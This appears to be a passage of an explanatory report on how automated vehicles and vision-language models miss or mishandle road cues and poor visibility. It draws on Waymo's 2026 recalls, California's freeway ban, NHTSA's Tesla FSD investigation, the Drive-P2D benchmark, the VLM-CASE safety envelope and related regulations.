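VLMs may be prone to the dangerous version of this error. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL with a simple prompt recognised fewer than a quarter of the fully wet roads.

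### Missed cues, outweighed cues and weak responses

A car can fail to act properly on a scene cue in three ways:

- It misses the cue. Perception doesn't report that a lane is closed, so planning treats the lane as open.
- It detects the cue, but another goal outweighs it. Perception reports the cones, and planning drives between them anyway to get away from a merging lorry.
- It detects the cue and responds too weakly. The car slows down for deep water when it should stop.

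These failures need different fixes. More training images may help a model detect cues it misses, but they won't correct a planner that sets the wrong priorities.

Perception errors and planning errors can look identical from outside the car. Many planners assign a penalty to each possible path and choose the path with the lowest penalty. The expected penalty for entering a lane that may be closed is *p·C*, where *p* is the probability of a closure according to perception and *C* is the penalty for driving in a closed lane. Suppose that staying beside the lorry carries a penalty of 60 points. If perception gives a closure probability of only 0.3 and *C* is 150, the expected penalty for entering the lane is 45 points, so the car enters. If the probability is 0.9 but *C* is only 50, the expected penalty is also 45 points, and the car still enters.

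Perception was at fault in the first example, and the penalty was too low in the second. With a probability of 0.9 and a penalty of 150, the expected penalty would be 135 and the car would stay out. An engineer can tell the two cases apart from the car's internal records, but not from a video of the drive.

### Braking for nothing

A system can also respond to something that isn't there, for example by braking for a closure when the cones it has detected are on the back of a lorry. If the car behind travels at the same speed and can brake equally hard, it will avoid a collision only if its following time is longer than its driver's reaction time. At 100 km/h, a driver who follows one second behind and takes 1.5 seconds to react would need about 14 metres more room to stop without hitting the car in front.

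Stopping completely in a live lane also endangers traffic that arrives later. On the wet road with 60 metres of visibility, a driver approaching at 100 km/h would hit the stopped car at about 82 km/h.

How sure should a system be before it brakes? If a missed hazard costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, braking is worthwhile when

*p > F / (F + M)*

where *p* is the probability that the hazard is real. If a miss is 100 times as costly as a false alarm, the car should brake at a probability of only 1%. But *F* depends on the manoeuvre. Easing off the accelerator costs very little, while an emergency stop in dense traffic can cause a crash. A sensible system would therefore slow gently on weak evidence and stop only on strong evidence.

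California may soon have better data on false alarms. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for automated vehicles, requires companies to report hard braking and immobilised vehicles (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). These reports won't count false alarms directly, because some hard braking is the right response, such as when a child runs into the road.

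### Floodwater and a school bus

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs driverless robotaxis. Its safety recalls give the public some insight into how such cars fail, because NHTSA, the federal regulator, publishes manufacturers' own reports on the defects. Waymo owns its cars, so a recall normally means that it changes their software or restricts where they drive.

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" but continued at reduced speed. This is the clearest example of a weak response in Waymo's filings. At 64 km/h on a wet road, a car needs about 59 metres to stop, assuming a one-second reaction time. Waymo doesn't say how far away the car detected the water, but it describes the defect as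 slowing without stopping, which suggests that late detection was not the main problem.

Perception may still have contributed, because the car may have recognised the water but not how deep it was. Slowing down is a reasonable response to a shallow puddle, but if the car could not tell the depth, the planner should not have proceeded.

Waymo responded the same day by limiting when and where its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads with a high risk of flooding. This narrowed the operational design domain but did not change how the cars responded to floodwater. NHTSA's May 11 letter to the company, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), described the final remedy as still under development.

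NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, from an earlier recall, describes a Waymo car that slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a school bus in September 2025 but drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo updated its software, but Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had released the fix.

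### Thirteen cars in closed work zones

Waymo's June 2026 safety recall concerned freeway roadworks and followed two groups of incidents, which the company describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

In the first group of incidents, one on April 11 and five on April 19, Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed freeway entrance ramps and entered work zones on the freeway. Waymo states that the cars "did not recognize" the signs. The roadworks had been planned in advance, so a reliable digital notice could have kept the cars away even if perception failed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve its awareness of closures and its response to them.

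On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says its software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the work zone, so the cars may have detected the work zone and entered it anyway. The filing doesn't say which explanation applies to which car. SAGE, the planner by Liu and colleagues, has a rule check that rejects paths like the ones these cars took.

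The defect includes both entering the work zone and driving through it "at speed". SFist (2026) quotes a rider who wrote on May 19 that a Waymo had entered a closed freeway and "sped up to highway speeds through construction trucks" while police chased it. The rider may have been in one of the seven cars. A car that enters by mistake can reduce the danger by slowing down, since at 30 km/h on a dry road it needs only about 13 metres to stop.

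Waymo's remedy covered all three kinds of failure. The new software was supposed to recognise freeway work zones better and give them more priority over other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a work zone, a small precaution when the evidence is weak. Waymo also improved its response to emergency vehicles in work zones and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a work zone. Every car capable of driverless operation had the software by June 29.

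### California's freeway ban

The problem recurred on November 5, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break, a manoeuvre in which officers drive slowly ahead of traffic to hold it back. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder. It presumably detected the patrol vehicles, since it steered around them, but it seems not to have recognised that they were holding traffic back.

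On November 11, the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. It found that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered work zones where people were working. According to the DMV, this happened despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). To lift the ban, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain, so a good recognition score alone would not be enough.

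Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets while it reviewed their performance, but continued to provide more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the company was still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

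### The November safety recalls

Waymo filed two more safety recalls on November 19. One, 26E086, covers closed freeway lanes. Rivers counts eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. All 11 happened after Waymo installed the June remedy, so the remedy was incomplete.

A further update didn't solve the problem. According to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), Waymo changed its software on November 6 to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three of its cars entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed. By the end of November, Waymo had no final remedy and was keeping its driverless cars off freeways in the meantime.

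Wilkins also quotes a description of the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes the quote to the DMV but links to the federal filing, which is probably its source. The description again combines a failure to recognise with a failure to respond.

The other safety recall concerns people who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions at first, but apparently failed to stay stopped when something briefly blocked the officer from view. The system had recognised the signal but didn't keep following the instruction once the officer was out of sight. A model that processes each frame separately is especially prone to this error, because the frames without the officer contain no instruction. Waymo completed a software update for this problem on November 6, before it filed the recall.

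| Safety recall | Vehicles | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26E026, May 2026 | 3,791 | A car slowed for floodwater but did not stop | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final remedy to follow |
| 26E035, June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway work zones 13 times | Software update, complete by June 29 |
| 26E086, November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times | Freeway driving paused, no final remedy by November 30 |
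| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | A car collided after losing sight of an officer directing traffic | Software update, complete by November 6 |

### Conflicting dates and counts

Published accounts of these events disagree on several details, but most of the differences have a simple explanation.

- **The ban.** The DMV imposed it on November 11, and it became public on November 17. Both dates refer to the same order.
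- **The three cars.** The DMV cites three cars on November 5, while the federal filing mentions three on November 9. These are separate events. The cars from November 5 are probably among the eight incidents up to November 6, which would make the autumn total 11 and not 14.
- **The return to freeways.** MyNewsLA dates it to late July. Waymo gives June 25 in a filing that it submitted on July 2, so the return must have started before late July. Service may have expanded gradually after that.
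- **The filing dates.** The published report on floodwater has the date May 6, but the regulator's letter gives May 1. For the June safety recall, the first version published by NHTSA has the date June 17, while a letter from NHTSA (2026) gives June 12. The gap is five days in both cases, which suggests a difference in procedure more than a mistake.
- **The number of vehicles.** The figures 3,791, 3,871 and 4,488 belong to different safety recalls. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave 3,871 for the November filings, but that is the June figure.
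- **The number of cities.** Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counts 13 operating areas and Potter counts 15. Both list the same five with freeway service: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

### How far the Waymo cases count as evidence

The incidents show that Waymo, one of the most experienced robotaxi companies, had repeated trouble with closed lanes. They are much weaker evidence about the models in the earlier sections. Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, and the company doesn't attribute the errors to any one sensor or report whether rain, fog or darkness played a part. The errors therefore cannot show how well a camera-only network or a VLM would have recognised the same cones.

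Waymo's cars entered closed freeway sections at least 24 times in 2026, but the filings don't include a failure rate or the number of closures the cars handled correctly. The failure rate would be 2.4% if they met 1,000 closures, but 0.024% if they met 100,000. A fair comparison with people would also need the rate at which human drivers enter closed lanes by mistake.

Waymo points to its crash record, claiming, according to Potter, 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the miles its cars have driven without a person at the wheel. This record is compatible with the DMV's finding because it averages over all kinds of driving, of which freeway closures are probably a very small part. It also leaves out cases where a car endangers road workers by speeding past them but doesn't hit anyone.

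The lack of collisions in the 11 autumn incidents is only mildly reassuring. Even if every entry into a closure had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 11. The evidence could be even weaker, because cars that entered the same closure on the same night are not independent trials.

A ban limited to freeways fits this evidence fairly well. Waymo's overall record gives little reason to take its cars off city streets, but after two software changes, its cars were still entering closed lanes, which puts road workers at risk even if the average crash rate is low.

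### Scoring perception and decisions separately

Waymo's filings don't separate recognition from decision-making, but researchers can separate them by asking a model about both. *Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), originally called AutoDriDM, does this with 6,650 questions on 1,295 front-camera images from nuScenes, BDD100K and KITTI, a German driving dataset. Two experienced drivers answered each question independently, and a third person settled disagreements.

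The questions fall into six types. Two cover the most important object in the picture and its state, one covers weather and light, and one covers special factors such as roadworks, an accident or a broken-down vehicle. For the last two, the model has to choose the best action, such as slowing down or changing lanes, and then judge how risky some other action would be.

This table gives the zero-shot scores of seven of the 11 models in the main comparison, on a scale from 0 to 100, with sizes in billions of parameters:

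| Model | Weather and light | Special factors | Best action | Risk of an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 46.4 | 57.0 | 51.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.7 | 25.6 | 49.5 | 55.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 90 | 91.8 | 36.8 | 45.1 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 | 77.2 | 37.6 | 54.7 | 38.2 |
| Phi-4, 6 | 91.0 | 21.7 | 44.6 | 30.7 |
| LLaVA, 7 | 87.2 | 32.5 | 41.4 | 29.9 |
| Gemma 3, 27 | 63.5 | 7.2 | 50.4 | 31.7 |

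Phi-4 recognised weather and light almost as well as GPT-4.1 but was much worse at choosing an action. Gemma 3 was far behind Phi-4 on weather but ahead of it on actions. Across all 11 models, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.11. Eleven models are too few for a precise estimate, but a developer clearly shouldn't rely on weather scores when choosing a model to make driving decisions.

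The example risk question offers three answers, "absolutely safe", "moderate risk" and "extreme risk". If all the risk questions follow that format, random guessing would score about 33, which is higher than Phi-4, LLaVA or Gemma 3 scored.

Scores for special factors are low partly because of the marking. A model can select several answers, and it gets partial credit if it leaves one out but nothing if it includes a wrong one. A model that correctly reported roadworks would score zero if it also reported heavy traffic and the annotators did not. However, models score much higher on the weather questions, which use the same rule. This difference is consistent with the gap between recognition and hazard questions in earlier tests.

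Tang and colleagues also calculated correlations between perception and decision scores within single models. For two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, the correlations were mostly between −0.2 and 0.2. They conclude that better perception doesn't reliably lead to better decisions. That may be true, but weak correlations would also appear if the weather rarely affected the correct action. On an empty, straight road, "drive straight" can be right in both sunshine and light rain, so a model could misread the weather and still choose correctly.

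In a smaller but more revealing experiment, the researchers selected 60 pairs of very similar-looking images and asked for the best action in each image. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA was right on 45% of the individual images but never got both images in a pair right. If its errors were independent, it would have got both right in about 20% of pairs. It probably gave the same answer to both images when the correct answers differed. The 72-billion-parameter version got 48% of the images and 21% of the pairs right, close to the 23% of pairs expected from independent errors.

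In a separate analysis of high-risk scenes, GPT-4.1's score for the best action rose from 57 to 72, while LLaVA's fell from 41 to 21 and Phi-4's from 45 to 26. Slowing down or stopping is probably the best action more often in dangerous scenes, which would favour a cautious model, so GPT-4.1's higher score doesn't necessarily reflect a better understanding of danger.

All these results come from single images, so a model's choice doesn't affect what it sees next. The path-prediction tests on ROADWork have the same limitation. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, and each action changes the next image. Testers can repeat a route, changing only the weather or the lane layout, and count collisions, entries into closed lanes and needless stops.

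Closed-loop testing can also penalise a correct label that comes too late. Suppose one model recognises a fully closed road from 120 metres away and another from 60 metres. At 80 km/h on a wet road, a car that takes one second to react needs 85 metres to stop, so only the car using the first model would stop in time, even if both models correctly labelled a picture taken at 50 metres. But the simulator has to change the road friction along with the picture. If it adds rain to the image but leaves the tyres with dry-road grip, a model that drives too fast in the wet will pass the test.

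## Detecting poor visibility and responding to it

A car can slow down for poor visibility only if its software detects that visibility is poor. This is difficult because the software often has to use a camera's own images to judge whether that camera's view is degraded.

### How a car can tell that it sees poorly

The most direct method is to measure visibility. In the fog model, contrast falls with distance by the factor exp(−*βd*). Lane markings are convenient for measuring this because road crews paint them all alike. Suppose a painted dash 10 metres ahead is 50 brightness levels lighter than the asphalt, and one 40 metres ahead is only 20 levels lighter. Then

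*β = ln(50/20) / (40 − 10) ≈ 0.031 per metre*

and the visibility is about 98 metres. This works without any images labelled "foggy", but it needs markings. At night it can also report fog in clear air, because headlights light the nearer dash more strongly.

Dirt or water on the lens stays in the same part of the image while the scene moves past. Software can therefore look for patches that hardly change during several seconds of driving. The sky hardly changes either, so the program needs information about which parts of the image should be moving. This method also takes several seconds to detect a splash of mud.

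A model's uncertainty provides further evidence. One measure is the entropy of its answer,

*H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ*

where *pₖ* is the probability of label *k*. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. Developers can also train several networks separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning.

Another option is to train a classifier on images labelled as degraded. Tesla seems to have done this, because in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) NHTSA asks the company for the training data and alarm thresholds of two programs called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". Lowering any detector's threshold produces more false alarms, so NHTSA also asks what Tesla changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected how many real cases the system detected.

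### Why a confident model may give no warning

A detector returns an empty list both when the road is empty and when fog hides a lorry. It gives confidence scores only to objects it detects, so the missed lorry has no score that could serve as a warning. The same was true of the people whom the well-calibrated YOLO detectors missed at night.

A segmentation network assigns every pixel a label from a fixed list. If the list contains "road", "sky" and "car" but no "cannot see", a grey patch must get one of those labels. Grey patches in the training images were probably mostly road or sky, so the network may label the patch "road" with 95% probability and low entropy. Several networks trained on the same images may all do this, so their agreement is weak evidence that the label is correct. VLMs can be overconfident too, as Qwen3.5 apparently was in the glare test by Mammen and colleagues.

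A partial remedy is to compare what the model detects with what it should detect. If a car normally follows lane lines for 80 metres and now loses them after 30, it probably can't see as far as usual, whatever the model's confidence scores are. A stored map can also help by listing the signs that should be visible.

### Leaving enough time to respond

A car that detects poor visibility can slow down, warn the driver, hand over control or stop. The operator can also refuse the trip, as Waymo does when it limits driving in certain weather. Slowing down is usually the best first step because it leaves more time for the other responses.

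Suppose a system takes two seconds to detect fog and sound an alert, and the driver takes another three to look up, understand the situation and brake. At 100 km/h, the car travels 139 metres in those five seconds and needs another 56 to stop on a dry road, or 195 metres in total. If the driver can see only 60 metres, the car can stop within that distance only from about 38 km/h or less. A car that brakes by itself after one second could do so from 82 km/h. Handing over in thick fog is therefore a poor response unless the car has already slowed a lot.

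### The US investigation of Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. It relies on cameras alone. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. It also released a software update that added a system to detect when the cameras' visibility is degraded.

According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first phase of the investigation, the agency opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles on October 17, 2024, after four reported crashes. It later identified nine, including one that killed a person in November 2023 and another that injured someone. On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which can lead to a safety recall. The document opening that analysis, which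 has the same title and year, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and lists six more incidents for review.

The alleged defect is that FSD fails to detect when its performance is degraded and to warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

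The July letter lists glare, fog and airborne dust as relevant. It generally excludes conditions that a car can "clear", such as ordinary rain with wipers or darkness with headlights. The investigation is therefore poor evidence about night driving itself.

Most of what is public about Tesla's reply comes from NHTSA's summaries. Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. Tesla's analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla also said that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting.

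In April 2025 Tesla told investors that "direct photon-counting" eliminates degradation from glare. This seems to mean that the network uses the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture. Raw readings distinguish more brightness levels, so they can preserve detail that processing would turn white. But they can't recover a pixel that the sun has saturated, and they don't remove the fog or dust in front of an object.

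NHTSA's letter of July 2 contains 24 requests. Several concern timing, such as how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, alert the driver and disengage. NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A silent yellow alert may be less annoying when it is a false alarm, but a driver who is looking away is more likely to miss it.

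The letter also quotes 15 public statements and asks whether they are accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to take over in fog. In 2025 Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, had raised a related concern about a feature that appeared to encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD. A drowsy driver would react more slowly to a warning and so have even less time to brake.

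Tesla's answers were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of them, including those on photon counting, the nine crashes and the design of the alerts. By early December there was no public sign of a safety recall or of NHTSA closing the case.

Nine crashes are not enough to calculate a failure rate. NHTSA has asked for the miles driven with FSD each month, but those figures won't show how many miles were in fog or glare. Crash reports also leave out cases where the system warned in time and the driver braked. The findings are stronger evidence that the detector can fail in ordinary conditions than of how often it does.

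### Cameras alone or several sensors

The case for adding radar and lidar is that they fail in different conditions from cameras. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that sensors that disagree confuse the system and are riskier than a single type of sensor, according to 试驾备忘录 (2026), in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, a Chinese article generated by AI from public information. The article also says Tesla tried its own high-precision radar in some cars before abandoning it.

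Conflicts do occur, but a system doesn't have to treat both sensors as equally reliable. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a stopped car ahead. The radar reports one, while the camera reports nothing. Bayes' rule gives

*odds after = odds before × L(radar) × L(camera)*

where each *L* is the probability of that sensor's report if a car is there, divided by its probability if the road is empty. This simple form assumes that the sensors make their errors independently. Let the radar detect 80% of stopped cars and raise a false alarm on 5% of empty roads, so *L(radar)* is 16. If the camera detects 98% of stopped cars in clear air, its silence is strong evidence of an empty road, and the chance of a stopped car is about 0.3%. If it detects only 30% in fog, its silence means little, and the chance is about 10%. (Both cases assume a 1% false-alarm rate for the camera.) With the 1% braking threshold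 from the earlier example, the car should ignore the radar in clear air and brake in fog.

Resolving the conflict correctly thus depends on knowing how well the camera can see, so additional sensors make degradation detection more useful. Bijelic and colleagues used a similar idea in their network for combining sensor data, which measures the entropy in each part of each sensor's data and gives less weight to parts with little information.

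Lidar helps less in fog than people often assume. Fog scatters its near-infrared pulses about as strongly as visible light, and each pulse must pass through the fog twice. At a visibility of 100 metres, about 5% of the light survives the round trip to an object 50 metres away, while a camera gets 22% of the object's contrast. Droplets near the car also reflect light into the sensor. These effects help explain why dense fog lowered the lidar-only score in Bijelic and colleagues' tests but not the camera-only score. Falling snow adds false lidar returns too. Lidar does work in the dark, because it supplies its own light.

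Radar works better in fog because its waves, about 4 millimetres long in most cars, are hundreds of times longer than a fog droplet is wide. However, it is poor at resolving fine detail. An antenna 10 centimetres wide produces a beam roughly 4 metres across at 100 metres, which is wider than a traffic lane, so a simple radar may not show whether a stopped object is in the lane, beside it or on a bridge above. High-resolution radars reduce this problem with larger arrays of antennas.

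Measured results at night don't clearly favour either side. In Kidd and Spivey's pedestrian tests, the Subaru, which almost always stopped in time, used two forward cameras and no forward radar, while the Honda and the Mazda, which usually hit the mannequin, combined a camera with radar. The cars also had different software, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of radar, but it does show that adding radar doesn't guarantee good night-time braking. Waymo's closed-lane incidents similarly show that adding sensors doesn't guarantee correct handling of roadworks, because those cars carried cameras, lidar and radar.

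Tesla's internal records may provide better evidence. The company gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA has asked for the related tests and messages. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but the public doesn't know what the document measured. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage, says that Tesla engineers had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. It adds that Musk later conceded in a private message that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but argued that no satisfactory radar was available. If that account is right, the dispute was partly about the quality of the radar available at the time.

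### VLM-CASE

Slowing down in time also requires a link between the recognised conditions and the car's speed. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, built such a link and tested it in the CARLA simulator. Their system works in four steps:

1. Every two seconds, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL labels the front-camera image. It reports the road surface (dry, wet or snow), the weather (clear, heavy rain or dense fog), day or night, and the amount of artificial light.
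2. A table converts the surface label into a friction value *μ*: 0.8 for dry, 0.4 for wet and 0.2 for snow. The other labels produce an observability score *o* between 0 and 1.
3. These two numbers set the limits of a safety envelope, which is the set of steering and braking commands that the car may use.
4. A separate controller chooses a command within the envelope 20 times a second, without waiting for the VLM.

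The envelope is based on responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a set of formulas for distances that prevent a car from causing a collision if certain assumptions about braking and reaction times hold. The minimum gap to the vehicle ahead is

*gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2c) + m*

- *v* and *w* are the speeds of the car and the vehicle ahead.
- *ρ* is the car's response time, and *a* is the most it might accelerate during that time.
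- *b* is the braking available on the reported surface, which is *μg* up to the limit of the brakes.
- *c* is the hardest braking expected from the vehicle ahead.
- *m* is an extra margin that grows with speed and disappears when *o* is 1.

The envelope also accounts for braking and steering sharing the same grip. The combined acceleration, √(braking² + cornering²), must not exceed *μg*, which is about 1.96 m/s² on snow. Taking a bend with a radius of 100 metres at 50 km/h requires a cornering acceleration of 1.93 m/s², which leaves only 0.36 m/s² for braking. At 40 km/h, 1.52 m/s² is left. The controller therefore slows the car before a snowy bend.

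In the hardest test, the vehicle ahead braked suddenly to a stop. Each percentage comes from 18 runs, and success means that the car stopped safely without leaving its lane:

| Conditions | No safety envelope | VLM adjusts ordinary settings | Envelope fixed for a dry road and clear view | VLM-CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, clear day | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wet road, heavy rain at night | 50 | 78 | 94 | 100 |
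| Snowy road, clear night | 6 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

On snow with no vehicle ahead, the fixed envelope succeeded in 33% of runs, while VLM-CASE succeeded in all of them at an average of 44 km/h. When following a car at constant speed, VLM-CASE widened its average gap from 24 metres on a clear day to 48 metres on an unlit night.

These results depend on nearly perfect labels from the VLM. Before extra training, it got the road surface right in 84% of test images, the weather in 57% and all four labels in only 43%. Training on 8,448 simulated images raised the share with all four labels right to 98%. But the test images came from the same simulator and the same few categories, so real drizzle or patchy ice would be much harder to label.

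Yang and colleagues did not test deliberately wrong labels. The fixed envelope is the nearest substitute, because it acts as if the VLM always reported a dry road and a clear view. Its 50% success rate on snow suggests that consistently misidentifying the surface would remove much of the benefit. If the VLM mistakes snow for dry asphalt, the formula assumes four times as much grip as the road has, so its safety guarantee does not apply to that road.

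A brief error would probably do less harm than a persistent one. After training, the VLM mislabelled the road surface in 0.6% of test images. At one reading every two seconds, that would be about ten errors an hour. A system could lower its limits at the first report of snow but require several reports of a dry road before raising them again. It could also compare the label with wheel slip, although it can measure slip only once the car is on that surface.

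A more basic gap in VLM-CASE is that dense fog by itself doesn't lower the speed when the car has detected no vehicle ahead, because the observability score changes only the distance to a detected vehicle. This matters because FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead, or never detected it, in some of the crashes that NHTSA is investigating. A safer envelope would also limit speed so that the car can always stop within the distance it can see. The VLM also can't answer "cannot tell", so it has to choose a normal label even when mud covers the lens.

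### What the rules require

Under SAE's J3016 standard, the driver has to notice when a Level 2 system, such as FSD, is reaching the limits of its operational design domain (ODD). From Level 3 upwards, the system has to detect this itself. J3016 only defines these levels, so it doesn't oblige anyone to build a system that meets them.

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, requires automated lane keeping systems to have strategies for detecting and compensating for conditions that shorten their sensors' range. For example, a system might slow down, hand back control or refuse to switch on. EU Regulation 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022 for fully automated vehicles, requires the system to recognise the limits of its operational design domain (ODD) and anticipate leaving it. The conditions the regulation lists include rain, snow, fog, time of day and light intensity.

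US federal safety standards have no equivalent requirement yet. NHTSA plans to ask for public comment on how to test the abilities of automated systems. Meanwhile, it can treat a missing or late warning as a safety defect, as the Tesla investigation illustrates.

A US standard covers emergency braking at night, but it does not yet bind manufacturers. NHTSA adopted the standard, FMVSS 127, in 2024, and most manufacturers have to comply by September 1, 2029. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins, new cars and light trucks must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

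On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that date to September 1, 2031. The proposal has a 60-day comment period, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule, although the headline of the agency's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* suggests the change is complete. NHTSA justifies the delay by citing preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which current systems had trouble consistently avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group quoted in Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026), calls the delay unnecessary and points out that the government is speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles that use the same kind of braking.

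The proposal would also add procedures for checking that a braking system can detect its own malfunction and alert the driver. This is related to detecting poor visibility, but a camera facing a low sun may see poorly while working as designed. The standard's braking tests also exclude rain and fog, so a car could pass them all and still give no warning when fog hides the road.
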